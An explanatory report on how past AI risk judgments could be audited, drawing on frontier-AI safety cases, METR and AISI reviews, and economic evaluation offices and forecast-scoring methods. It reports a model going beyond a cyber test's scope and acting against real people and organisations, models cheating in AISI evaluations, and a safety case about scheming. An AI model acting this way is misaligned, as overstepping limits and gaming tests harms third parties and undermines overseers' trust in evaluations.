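METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report gives exact dates for the assessment, 16 February to 16 March 2026, which would help an auditor tell which evidence METR could have considered and which came too late.

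### A safety case reviewed from outside

Google DeepMind's case is different because the reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents. In 2025 the company published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the review, in which six people each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

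The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument openly but found gaps that affected the safety case's scope and its usefulness for decisions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research.

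DeepMind had reasoned that because people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers also challenged this premise, finding little evidence for it and offering two accidents as counterexamples. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes after deploying faulty code.

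Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, so the case against the premise rests mainly on CrowdStrike. The premise was about what ordinary oversight prevents, so one clear exception is enough to show that it needed better support, even though DeepMind could reply that an accident is not sabotage.

This review re-examined an argument from the previous year but did not test it against later events. Both counterexamples predate DeepMind's safety case, so the criticism does not rely on hindsight. The reviewers also recommended that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A later auditor could then compare that explanation with the model's subsequent behaviour. Without that explanation or a definition of severe harm, DeepMind and its critics could disagree about whether a particular incident had contradicted the claim.

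### Promised auditors and legal duties

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters named them in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards require. If the auditors look mainly at internal controls, they will be checking present practice and could miss a poor record of judging risk at a company whose controls are excellent.

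The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that there is enough to audit yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage. Her criticism is right about many of the ratings in the previous section, but less so about narrower claims, such as whether filters were running or whether a model had internet access. Some of the most useful corrections of 2026 concerned these narrower claims.

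*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a permanent system. It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

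Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically once an important one fails. Anthropic's February judgment on biological and chemical weapons assumed that filters covered contractors' traffic. Under such a rule, the judgment would have lapsed when the company learned that they did not, and readers would have known to stop relying on it. Someone would still have had to ask why Anthropic had believed the filters were on, and the rule does not make anyone responsible for that.

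Their proposed "auditor of auditors" might come closer to reviewing past judgments. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could hold AI auditors to account, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation. Outside evaluators also make risk judgments that it could review. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists dated evaluations of models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and somebody could compare the older ones with what those models later did.

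Existing rules push companies to update old risk assessments more than to check how accurate they were. The two main examples are the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53, and the EU code goes further. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the version published in July 2025, signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must generally do so at least every six months, with a log of what changed and why. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to review their general safety frameworks every year and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models. A company could meet either set of duties by replacing a mistaken assessment with a better one, without working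 out how the first went wrong, although the EU's change logs would give an auditor a starting point.

### Who checks the institutes?

AISI answers to ministers, first in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and now in the Cabinet Office. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its External Advisory Board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. The board could hardly have examined the institute's record by then, since AISI published its first technical results on the same day as the report.

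These advisers are well qualified, but some are close to the work. Bengio chaired the international scientific report on AI safety while AISI staff provided its secretariat, and two of the three named members were senior officials in the same government. A board like this can give good advice on what to test next, but an institute would want a review of its past errors to include at least some people who had no part in its work.

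In Britain, parliamentary select committees can question officials, and the National Audit Office examines whether public bodies spend money well, though the law bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives. In the United States, congressional committees, the Government Accountability Office and the Commerce Department's inspector general can all examine NIST, the American institute's parent agency. It is unclear whether any of these bodies has checked how accurate either institute's past risk judgments were. To check this properly, they would need technical staff and access to sensitive test results.

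Outside evaluators could help with these audits, but there are few of them and they already work with the institutes. METR, for example, is a partner of AISI and belongs to a NIST consortium on AI safety. It could still take part, but it would have to declare these ties, as it says it does for its ties to companies.

The most thorough published examination of an institute's own work concerns a July accident in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during an AISI test. AISI had set the model the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 attempts. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is. The institute published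 an incident report on 4 August. In October Anthropic, whose work AISI examines, released its own analysis of the incident alongside an independent one.

These were incident investigations, prompted by harm. But the incident stemmed from an earlier judgment that AISI could safely give models internet access during cyber tests. The institute has dropped the practice. A self-audit would examine what staff thought could go wrong when they adopted it, and check whether earlier models had also strayed outside their tests unnoticed.

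## How are independent evaluation offices set up?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under terms that changed from one review to the next. Some economic institutions have set such terms in advance, in writing. Their rules cover who appoints the evaluator, who receives the report, who picks the topics, who controls the money, which records the evaluator can see and who decides on publication.

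Each of these choices moves the evaluator closer to the institution or further from it. An insider knows how the work is done, where the records are and whom to ask, but an outsider has fewer colleagues to offend and is less likely to share the institution's assumptions. The table compares four arrangements with different trade-offs between inside knowledge and independence. The IMF's Executive Board is made up of directors who represent the member countries, and Court is the Bank of England's board. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts behind the UK government's budgets.

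| | IMF office | Bank of England office | Invited outsider (Stockton, Bernanke) | Review required by law (OBR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints the head or reviewer** | Executive Board, for one six-year term | Not specified in its terms of reference | Court | The OBR's non-executive members |
| **Reports to** | Executive Board | Chair of Court | Court | The non-executive members |
| **Who picks topics** | The office's Director | Chair of Court, usually after consulting other members | Court, in the terms of the invitation | The law sets the subject; the non-executive members narrow it |
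| **Budget** | Approved by the Board, separately from management's | Not specified, except that Court can authorise temporary extra resources | Agreed for each review | Agreed for each review |
| **Records** | Nearly all, with three exceptions | All that the office considers necessary | Agreed for each review | Agreed for each review |
| **Publication** | Expected, unless the Board exceptionally objects | Expected, but the Chair of Court decides | The Bank published both reviews | Past reviews are public |

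### The IMF's office

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, founded in 2001, answers to its Board. According to the office's history of its first decade, the Board had discussed a weaker design in January 1993. Staff proposed an evaluation office that they called independent, but the Managing Director, who runs the IMF, would have appointed its head.

Under the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Terms of Reference*, the Board appoints the Director for a six-year term, which it can extend by one year in exceptional circumstances. The Director cannot serve a second term or join the IMF's regular staff afterwards. The office is independent of management and works "at arm's-length" from the Board, meaning the Board does not direct its evaluations. But the Board approves the office's budget and can dismiss the Director at any time, so the office is less protected from the Board than from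 management.

The Director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office chooses what to evaluate. The office's first evaluation policy, *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025), divides the choice into four stages. The office first collects suggestions from the Board, management, staff, governments, outside groups and the public. It then cuts them down to about ten. Next, it discusses the list with the Board's members and publishes it. Finally, the Director picks one or more topics and explains why. The office published its latest list, *Possible Topics for Future IEO Evaluations, 2026–27* (2025), in November 2025. By April 2026 it had announced two choices, the IMF's advice on monetary policy and the IMF's handling of political economy, according to the office's *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2026).

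These stages respond to an outside criticism. García-Silva, Sembene and Jin (2024), in *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability*, reviewed the office for the Board and called its way of choosing topics "loose and unstructured". They found no written record of why the Director had selected some topics and rejected others. They saw it as a mark of the office's independence that the Board does not formally endorse the choice. Even so, more than 80% of the IMF staff who answered their survey thought that management and the IMF's strategy department had at least some influence on which topics were chosen. Such influence can do more damage than influence over a draft, because evaluators will not find errors in subjects they never examine.

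The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office is small. Its budget for the 2026 financial year is $7.86 million (Independent Evaluation Office, *Annual Report 2025*, 2025), about 0.5% of the IMF's net administrative budget of $1,551.7 million (IMF, *FY2027-FY2029 Medium-Term Budget*, 2026). The office has 18 posts, and more than half of its team came from outside the IMF's staff.

The Director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office drafts its budget request, and the Board considers it outside the budget process that management controls. The IMF's *Budget Proposal for the Independent Evaluation Office for FY2023* (2022) says this separate process was meant to establish the office's independence and let the Board judge its budget on the merits. The office's budget has not grown in real terms since the 2011 financial year, though the IMF's own budget is also roughly what it was two decades ago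 in real terms. A budget this steady makes it hard to punish the office quietly for a harsh report, but it also gives the office no more money when the IMF takes on new kinds of work.

Under a 2025 policy, IMF staff must give the evaluation office the documents it requests, but they may withhold legally privileged material, personal information about employees or job candidates, and anything within management's "zone of privacy". This zone covers confidential exchanges between the IMF's top managers and people outside, as well as those within and between the managers' own offices. An evaluator checking whether leaders had toned down a warning might need these exchanges. The office's terms of reference mention only the exception for legal privilege, so the policy describes a narrower right of access than the document it is meant to clarify.

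If a department refuses a request, the chair of the Board's Evaluation Committee mediates, and the Board can settle the matter. The office can also ask any employee for an interview without telling management, and the employee has to accept.

The IMF's evaluation office alone drafts its reports. Staff comment on drafts, but the office need not follow their comments, and once its Director has approved the final text, nobody may change it except to correct minor factual errors. Management's comments are published alongside the report. Only the Board can stop publication, and only in exceptional cases, which protects reports that criticise management better than those that criticise the Board. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's review of the company's misalignment rating.

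Over the past decade, the office's evaluations have taken about 23 months on average and included around nine background papers each. The office now aims for about 18 months, or 12 for narrow topics. Even that would be slow for AI safety institutes. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double almost five times in 23 months. An evaluation that took that long could still explain how an institute had reached its judgment, but the institute would probably have changed its tests several times by then.

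### The Bank of England's office

The Bank of England put its evaluators inside the Bank. Ashley and Paterson (2016), who both worked in the office, explain the choice from its point of view in *The Bank of England's Independent Evaluation Office*. The Bank wanted evaluations to help its staff learn. It also wanted to avoid weakening its policy committees or Court's oversight of the Bank. To protect the office's impartiality, the Bank placed it outside the usual reporting lines and let it call on outside experts.

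Under the Bank of England's *Terms of Reference for the Independent Evaluation Office*, one person, the Chair of Court, sets the office's remit and work programme, receives its reports and has the final say on publication. The Chair and most other members of Court are not Bank executives, but the Governor and deputy governors also sit on Court, and the Chair typically consults its members about the programme. The office's Director needs the Chair to commission work on an awkward subject, whereas the Director of the IMF's evaluation office can go ahead after hearing objections.

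When choosing what to evaluate, Court favours areas where the Bank has new legal responsibilities, work that cuts across several parts of the Bank, and work that could seriously affect its reputation or balance sheet. The terms of reference set a target of about two in-depth evaluations a year. The office's programme for 2024/25 lists only one, on the Bank's supervision of financial market infrastructure such as payment systems. That evaluation was not due to start until autumn 2025.

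This closeness gives the Bank's office wider access than the IMF's. Its terms grant unrestricted access to any Bank records it considers necessary and list no exceptions. The office recruits permanent staff for their expertise in the Bank's main policy work and borrows others from elsewhere in the Bank. For its 2015 review of the Bank's forecasts, it also had a senior advisory group from across the Bank, and an outside professor checked its statistical methods.

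According to the Bank of England's *Independent Evaluation Office* page, the office's Director, Melissa Davey, joined the Bank as a graduate in 1998 and later led the area that oversees the Monetary Policy Report, where the Bank publishes its inflation forecasts. Few outsiders could know as much about how the Bank makes a forecast. But if Court commissioned a review of forecasts from Davey's time in that job, somebody else would have to lead it for the findings to be credible.

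An evaluator can be separate from an institution and still have little authority to judge it. The National Audit Office is entirely separate from the Bank of England, but it may not question the merits of decisions by the Bank's policy committees. The Bank's own evaluation office, however, may review the committees' past decisions.

### Inviting an outsider

Court can instead ask an outsider to lead a review. In 2012, two years before the office existed, David Stockton, a former research director at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting ability. In 2023, after the Bank failed to foresee a surge in inflation, Court asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to lead a review. Central Banking's *BoE publishes terms of reference for Bernanke review* describes it as a response to criticism of that failure. The Bank announced the review in May, named Bernanke in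 July and published the terms in September.

An outside reviewer like Bernanke does not need the Bank's approval and would risk their reputation by being too lenient. But they have to learn a lot in a short time from the people under review. The Bank's evaluation office can partly help with this. It can help Court find a suitable reviewer and then support that person throughout the review, as it did when Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, reviewed the transparency of the Bank's interest-rate committee in 2014.

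The research firm Exante Data objected in 2023 that support from the Bank's own office would leave "a considerable hold over the pen inside the Bank", and said readers should lower their expectations. It also thought the review looked like an attempt to fend off outside criticism.

The objection has some force, because whoever gathers the evidence and writes the first draft can shape a report without changing its conclusions. But Exante Data was making a prediction, months before Bernanke reported. His report, published in April 2024, was critical of the Bank. It found that some of the Bank's main forecasting software was seriously out of date, and recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts, the shaded graphs it had long used to show uncertainty. Outsiders can't know whether a team with no Bank staff would have been harsher, but a published list of who drafted each part would have helped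 them judge.

Court limited the review more visibly in its terms, specifying that it was not an "ex-post review of policy decisions". Bernanke could examine how the Bank made and used forecasts, but was not asked to judge whether it had raised interest rates too late. Such a limit can be reasonable if the purpose is to improve the forecasts, and at least readers can see it. An AI company would be setting a similar limit if it invited a reviewer to examine its testing methods but not its decisions to release models.

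METR's reviews of Anthropic are closest to this arrangement, and they share its main weakness, which is that the institution decides whether to invite reviewers. It will be under most pressure to do so after a public failure, as the Bank was in 2023, and under least pressure after a badly reasoned judgment that happened to turn out well.

### Reviews required by law

A legal duty takes that decision away from the institution. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires the OBR's non-executive members to appoint someone to review its reports at least once every five years. Kevin Page, formerly Canada's parliamentary budget officer, led the first review in 2014, and the OECD carried out the next in 2020. The same Act requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its own forecasts at least once a year, so it has to publish its errors even in years when its forecasts were poor.

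Laws differ on who commissions the reviewer, which affects the distance between the reviewer and the institution under review. The OBR's reviewers are chosen by people within the OBR who don't write its forecasts. Ashley and Paterson describe a similar rule in Ireland, where the central bank must commission regular reviews of its regulatory work from international peers. In Sweden, parliament commissions a review of monetary policy every four years. This creates more distance, and the reviewers have more freedom than Bernanke had. Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the Swedish central bank's policy from 2010 to 2015, including its interest rate decisions.

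But each reviewer arrives without the knowledge that a permanent office builds up, and leaves before the institution has acted on the report. Because the timetable is fixed, an institution that makes a serious mistake just after one review may also wait nearly five years for the next, by which time staff have left and memories have faded. A small body may still prefer this arrangement, because it would struggle to staff an evaluation office with people who had no part in the work under review.

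### Evaluating work that is still under way

All four arrangements mostly cover finished work. According to García-Silva and colleagues, however, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group can also evaluate programmes while the Bank is still designing them or carrying them out, so that the Board and management can correct them in time. The IMF's office has traditionally had less freedom to do this, because under its terms it must avoid interfering with current operations.

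The two offices also differ in size and output. The *Guide to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office* (2015), by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors both institutions, put the budget of the World Bank's evaluation group at 1.2% of the Bank's total, more than twice the IMF office's share of the IMF's budget. The Bank's group planned nine thematic and corporate evaluations and four or five on individual countries for the 2026 financial year, according to the World Bank's *Report to the Board from the Committee on Development Effectiveness*. The IMF's office has capacity for about two evaluations a year. It regards its small size as a choice that allows deeper evaluations and gives each one more attention from the IMF's Board.

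The contrast has narrowed since García-Silva and colleagues urged the IMF's office to start earlier too. Its 2025 policy added "early-stage" evaluations, which can examine how well the IMF is carrying out a policy and what results are likely. An early-stage evaluation of the IMF's work on climate change came out in June 2026. In *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026), the Bretton Woods Project expected the evaluation's recommendations to feed into reviews of IMF lending and surveillance already in progress. An evaluation that waited for final results would have come too late for those reviews.

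Starting early has two drawbacks. The outcome is still unknown, so evaluators can assess only the reasoning and the first results, not whether a judgment was right. And if the institution takes the evaluators' advice, they will later have to evaluate work they helped to shape. An AI safety institute could reduce the second problem by giving the later review to different people.

### Who evaluates the evaluators?

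Outside panels evaluate the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. The office's terms of reference required the Board to start a first external evaluation within three years of the office's launch, and panels reported in 2006, 2013, 2018 and 2024. *The IMF and the Learning Organization*, by the office itself, reproduces the questions put to one panel, which had to consider whether the office was independent in practice, whether people inside and outside the IMF saw it as independent, and whether its mix of insiders and outsiders helped.

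The Board oversees both the office and the panels that evaluate it. For the third panel, the chair of the Board's Evaluation Committee approved the terms of engagement, and the Board kept the decision on whether to publish, with a strong presumption in favour of doing so, according to the IMF (2017). The Bank of England's terms of reference do not require anyone to evaluate its office.

The written topic procedure and the early-stage evaluations at the IMF's office both came from the 2024 panel's recommendations. The panel's evidence about the office's independence is less solid, because only 10–15% of the people it surveyed replied, a much lower share than for earlier panels. About 60% of the IMF staff who answered rated the office independent or very independent, roughly 20 percentage points fewer than in 2017, but the fall may partly reflect who chose to answer.

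García-Silva and colleagues also chose not to assess the recommendations of particular evaluations. They examined the office's topics, independence, resources and procedures, and relied on interviews and surveys for opinions about individual reports. A panel can therefore approve of an evaluation office without finding out whether it was right about the IMF's mistakes. The office does some of this checking itself. Between 2013 and 2019 it published ten updates to its earlier evaluations, and its 2025 policy provides for "stock-taking" evaluations to check whether old findings still hold.

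## How can an old judgment be scored fairly?

Scoring rules for an institution's old judgments should give the same answer whether or not the reviewer likes the institution. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is a useful model because the Bank published its methods, data and code along with the results. Bank staff wrote the report after Bernanke recommended that they identify and explain significant forecast errors. The Bank's evaluation office had carried out the previous large exercise, in 2015, so this time the reviewers were closer to the work they were judging. Outsiders can rerun the calculations with the published code, which partly makes up for that closeness. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, explains the methods.

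### Choosing what to compare

The staff scored forecasts of inflation, GDP growth, wage growth and unemployment that the Bank made between February 2015 and August 2025. They looked at four horizons, from the current quarter to three years ahead, and calculated an error for each forecast:

error = outcome − forecast

A positive error means that the forecast was too low.

Auditors also need to decide which version of the outcome to score a judgment against. UK statisticians do not revise the headline inflation rate, but they often revise GDP, so the Bank used the GDP estimate available three years later where one existed. For forecasts since August 2021, the typical error in the Bank's estimate of current GDP growth was 0.5 percentage points against the first official figures and 1.4 points against the later ones. The later figures are nearer the truth but further from what anyone could have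 known at the time. AI test results can change in the same way. AISI, for example, discovered that models had cheated in its cyber evaluations.

The staff also compared the Bank's forecasts with benchmark forecasts to see whether somebody else, or a simple formula, would have done better. To avoid hindsight, they fitted the benchmark models for each quarter using only the data available at that time, including figures that statisticians later corrected, and then projected forward.

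This rule keeps later data out of the comparison but not later ideas. One benchmark is the version of COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, that the Bank adopted in February 2025. Its designers had improved how it handles energy prices because of what happened in 2021 and 2022. The staff fed it old data, but nobody at the Bank could have used that version in 2021. An AI safety institute would face the same problem if it reran a 2024 test with 2026 methods. It would learn what the AI model could do, but not what testers could have found in 2024.

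### Accuracy, unbiasedness and efficiency

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to outcomes. The Bank's main measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), where *e* is the error of each forecast and *N* is the number of forecasts:

RMSE = √( (1/*N*) × Σ *e*² )

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 points have an average size of 2, but their RMSE is about 2.4.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) penalizes a forecast that is two points too high as much as one that is two points too low. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) argues that a fair evaluation should allow for a central bank that may consider one kind of error worse than the other. An AI safety institute almost certainly does, because missing a real danger is usually more harmful than raising a false alarm. The institute would need to write down how much worse one error is than the other before it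 knew which kind it had made.

Unbiasedness means that errors do not lean in one direction. The test takes the mean error and asks whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain:

mean error = (1/*N*) × Σ *e*

The table gives the Bank's results for inflation, in percentage points.

| Inflation forecasts | 2015–19 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, one year ahead | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| RMSE, two years ahead | 0.6 | 4.9 |
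| Mean error, one year ahead | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Mean error, two years ahead | 0.1 | 3.9 |

An average error can hide biases in opposite directions. The Bank's one-year-ahead forecasts of wage growth were on average 0.5 points too high in 2015–19 and 2.7 points too low in 2022–25, so the errors partly cancel over the whole decade. Abiry and colleagues therefore also calculate the bias over a moving window of 16 quarters, which shows the shift from forecasts that were too high to forecasts that were too low.

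The verdict can also depend on how reviewers treat extreme errors. In 2024, two Bank economists, Kanngiesser and Willems, found the Bank's inflation forecasts unbiased. They covered a different period, and some of their methods reduced the influence of outliers. These differences may explain part of the disagreement with the 2026 report. Such methods make sense when one unusual quarter would otherwise outweigh forty ordinary ones, but they would suit AI risk badly because the extreme errors are the ones people care about.

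Efficiency means making good use of the information available. One test, the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, fits a straight line through past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × forecast + *u*

Here *u* is the part of the outcome that the line leaves unexplained. If the forecasts need no correction, β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 1. If β₁ is 0.5, outcomes have moved only half as much as the forecasts, and the forecaster could have done better by moving the forecasts less. The Bank's inflation forecasts passed this test up to two years ahead but failed at three years, and its unemployment forecasts failed at every horizon.

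A second efficiency test checks whether forecasters' recent revisions predict their next one. If forecasters take in news promptly, they should not. The Bank's unemployment forecasts failed this test too, which suggests that its forecasters took in news gradually. An institute that raises its estimate of some danger a little every quarter could apply the same test, although it would need several years of revisions.

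### Separating shocks from faulty models

In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then fall gradually to about 2%. Inflation instead reached 11.1% in October 2022, more than 8 points above the mid-2021 forecasts. In the quarterly figures the staff used for scoring, the largest error was 8.2 points, in the last quarter of 2022.

The Bank's forecasts are conditional, meaning they take certain things as given, such as energy prices following the path that financial markets expect. To find out how much of the gap was bad luck, the staff reran the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that actually occurred. The new forecast was about 4 points higher, so surprises in energy prices account for about half of the gap.

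The Bank of England links the energy shock to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which its forecasters could hardly have predicted six months earlier. But by the report's own figures, gas prices had already risen by more than 600% in the year to January 2022. Most of that rise came after the August 2021 forecast, but the forecasters had less excuse for errors in the forecasts they made over the following winter.

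The other half of the gap is harder to classify. Prices charged by the UK's trading partners rose more than expected, which added almost 1 point under the Bank's usual assumptions about how such prices affect British shop prices. The staff estimate that they added 2 points more because they affected shop prices faster and more fully than the Bank had assumed. The report counts all 3 points as "global factors", but the extra 2 could just as well count as model error, since the Bank had underestimated how strongly foreign prices would affect British ones. Reclassifying them would attribute about a quarter of the peak error to the model.

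The split also depends on the model used. When Abiry and colleagues ran a similar exercise in COMPASS, surprises in the assumptions accounted for 5.7 of the 8.2 points. They warn that the same error will have different explanations in different models, and that choosing between explanations takes judgment.

The Bank's medium-term forecasts after 2022 were repeatedly too low. Among forecasts made from August 2021 onwards (a different set from those in the table), inflation two years later was on average nearly 2 points higher than predicted, and wage growth was nearly 3 points higher. Surprises in energy prices and the other assumptions explain little of this. For part of the period, energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed, which should have brought inflation in below forecast.

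The Bank's main explanation is that higher prices led to larger wage rises, which kept prices rising. It also thinks workers and firms may have made lasting changes to how they set wages and prices. Either would mean the Bank misunderstood something about the economy, which is a more serious finding than the larger error of 2022. The evidence is thin, though, with 13 one-year-ahead errors and only five three-year-ahead ones.

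### Did the Bank react too slowly?

A forecaster who could not have foreseen a shock can still be slow to respond to it. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the Bank's failures, but argue that "tardy reactions also mattered". They say that if successive short-range forecasts are too low by a growing amount, the trend has probably changed and the forecaster should change the model. In *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation* (2025), they argue that the Bank would have seen this pattern if it had monitored its errors in real time.

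Figures in the Bank's technical paper give some support to this. The November 2021 inflation forecast was 1.7 percentage points too low for the next quarter, and the February 2022 forecast was 2.1 points too low for the quarter after that. Before the pandemic, the Bank's typical error when forecasting a year ahead was 0.6 points. Its successive forecasts for the last quarter of 2022 were 3.4% in November 2021, 5.8% in February, 10.2% in May and 13.1% in August. Inflation in that quarter was 10.8%.

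The August figure shows the risk of reacting faster. By then the Bank had caught up and overshot, partly because it assumed energy prices would stay high, and the government then capped them for households. A rule that extends a steep trend can go wrong in the same way when the trend turns. Castle concedes part of this in INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, saying that their forecasts are very accurate "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift".

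Castle and colleagues also developed their case after inflation had surged and then fallen, so even if they used only real-time data, they knew which kind of method would do well. A fairer test would fix the rule now and apply it to the next surprise. The Bank's staff seem open to this, since Abiry and colleagues describe the approach as a possible extension to their toolkit.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

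The Bank's main defence is that others did no better. To compare accuracy, the staff divided each benchmark's RMSE by the Bank's, so a ratio above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. For inflation one year ahead, the ratio was 1.2 for a simple model that predicts inflation from its own recent values and 1.1 for the average of outside forecasters. At two and three years, nearly all the ratios were 1.0. The ratio for COMPASS was 0.9, so the model run mechanically was slightly more accurate than the forecast that staff and policymakers had adjusted by hand, although this version of the model had the benefit of later ideas.

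The Bank concludes that none of the alternatives would have outperformed it over the decade. That is about right for inflation but too generous for unemployment, where the simple model's RMSE for the current quarter was only 0.3 times the Bank's. The report attributes this partly to repeated changes in the end date of the pandemic furlough scheme.

Coroneo's separate evaluation also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts beat common statistical benchmarks and roughly matched those of professional forecasters. Bernanke had found the errors of the Bank and outside forecasters "barely distinguishable". Hargreaves Lansdown's *Bank of England forecasts in the dock as Bernanke verdict looms* quotes Philip Shaw, an economist at the bank Investec, as having "absolutely no relative criticism at all" of the Bank's performance against its peers.

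The word "relative" matters in that quotation because a benchmark shows only whether a particular rival avoided an error. If all the rivals made the same error, none looks worse than the others, even if the error was avoidable. In 2022–25 the simple model and the Bank both forecast inflation two years ahead too low by an average of 3.9 percentage points. The Bank treats this similarity as a sign that shocks caused the apparent bias. But the simple model doesn't use data on wages, energy or supply chains. Its failure shows that extrapolating past inflation would not have helped, but it is little evidence of what a large staff of economists could have worked out.

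The benchmarks also all left out the energy crises of the 1970s, because the staff fitted the statistical models to data from 1997 onwards and COMPASS to data from 1987 onwards. In the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, David Hendry and John Muellbauer complain that the Bank dismissed that decade as irrelevant when challenged to test its model on it, even though it too had a war, an energy crisis and high inflation. Others reply that union membership, energy sources and trading partners have changed too much for a useful comparison. Hendry has a stake in the argument because he is promoting his own methods, but a benchmark that included the 1970s could at least have made a different mistake.

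Outside forecasters are not fully independent either, because they can read the Bank's forecasts and many of them probably use the same market prices. But forecasters also share some errors because inflation is hard to predict. *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* (2025) presents a new method that its developers consider better than the Bank's, except when forecasting one to three months ahead. They report that none of the models they tested predicted the rise in inflation around mid-2021.

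Cancer research offers a starker example of a shared error. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts predicted whether five repeat experiments would confirm the original findings. None did. Only 39% of the predictions were on the correct side of 50%, excluding those of exactly 50%. A reviewer who compared a typical expert in this group with the others would have rated them average, even though they did worse than a coin flip.

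AI companies and institutes read each other's reports, use many of the same tests and hire from the same small pool of people, so they are likely to share errors. An auditor should therefore include some benchmarks from outside this group, such as a simple trend line and the forecasts of credible people who disagreed at the time. The auditor should choose them by a rule that does not depend on who turned out to be right, because in any large crowd somebody will have been right by luck.

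### Scoring a probability

Inflation forecasts are mostly single numbers, but many AI risk judgments are estimates of how likely something is. The Bank has long published probabilities too, in its fan charts. The 2026 report does not score these probabilities, but outsiders have. For example, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) checks the calibration of the Bank's inflation forecasts up to six quarters ahead.

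The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score. For each forecast, *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how the US intelligence community's research agency used this formula to pick the winner of its forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015.

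Suppose an institute made ten judgments in January and checked them in December. All ten are invented.

| Judgment about the coming year | Probability | Happened? | (*f* − *o*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes the institute's hardest cyber range | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| A model under test reaches a system outside the test | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| A company confirms that someone stole its model's weights | 10% | No | 0.01 |
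| Investigators trace a power cut to an AI-run attack | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Novices with AI beat a control group in a planned laboratory trial | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Hired testers get past Model A's safeguards within a month | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| An open-weight model matches Model A's January cyber score | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A model cheats in at least one of the institute's tests | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
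| Model B solves half of a set of beginners' cyber tasks | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A developer publicly delays a release on safety grounds | 80% | No | 0.64 |

The last column adds up to 2.45, so the Brier score is 0.245. That is barely better than saying 50% every time.

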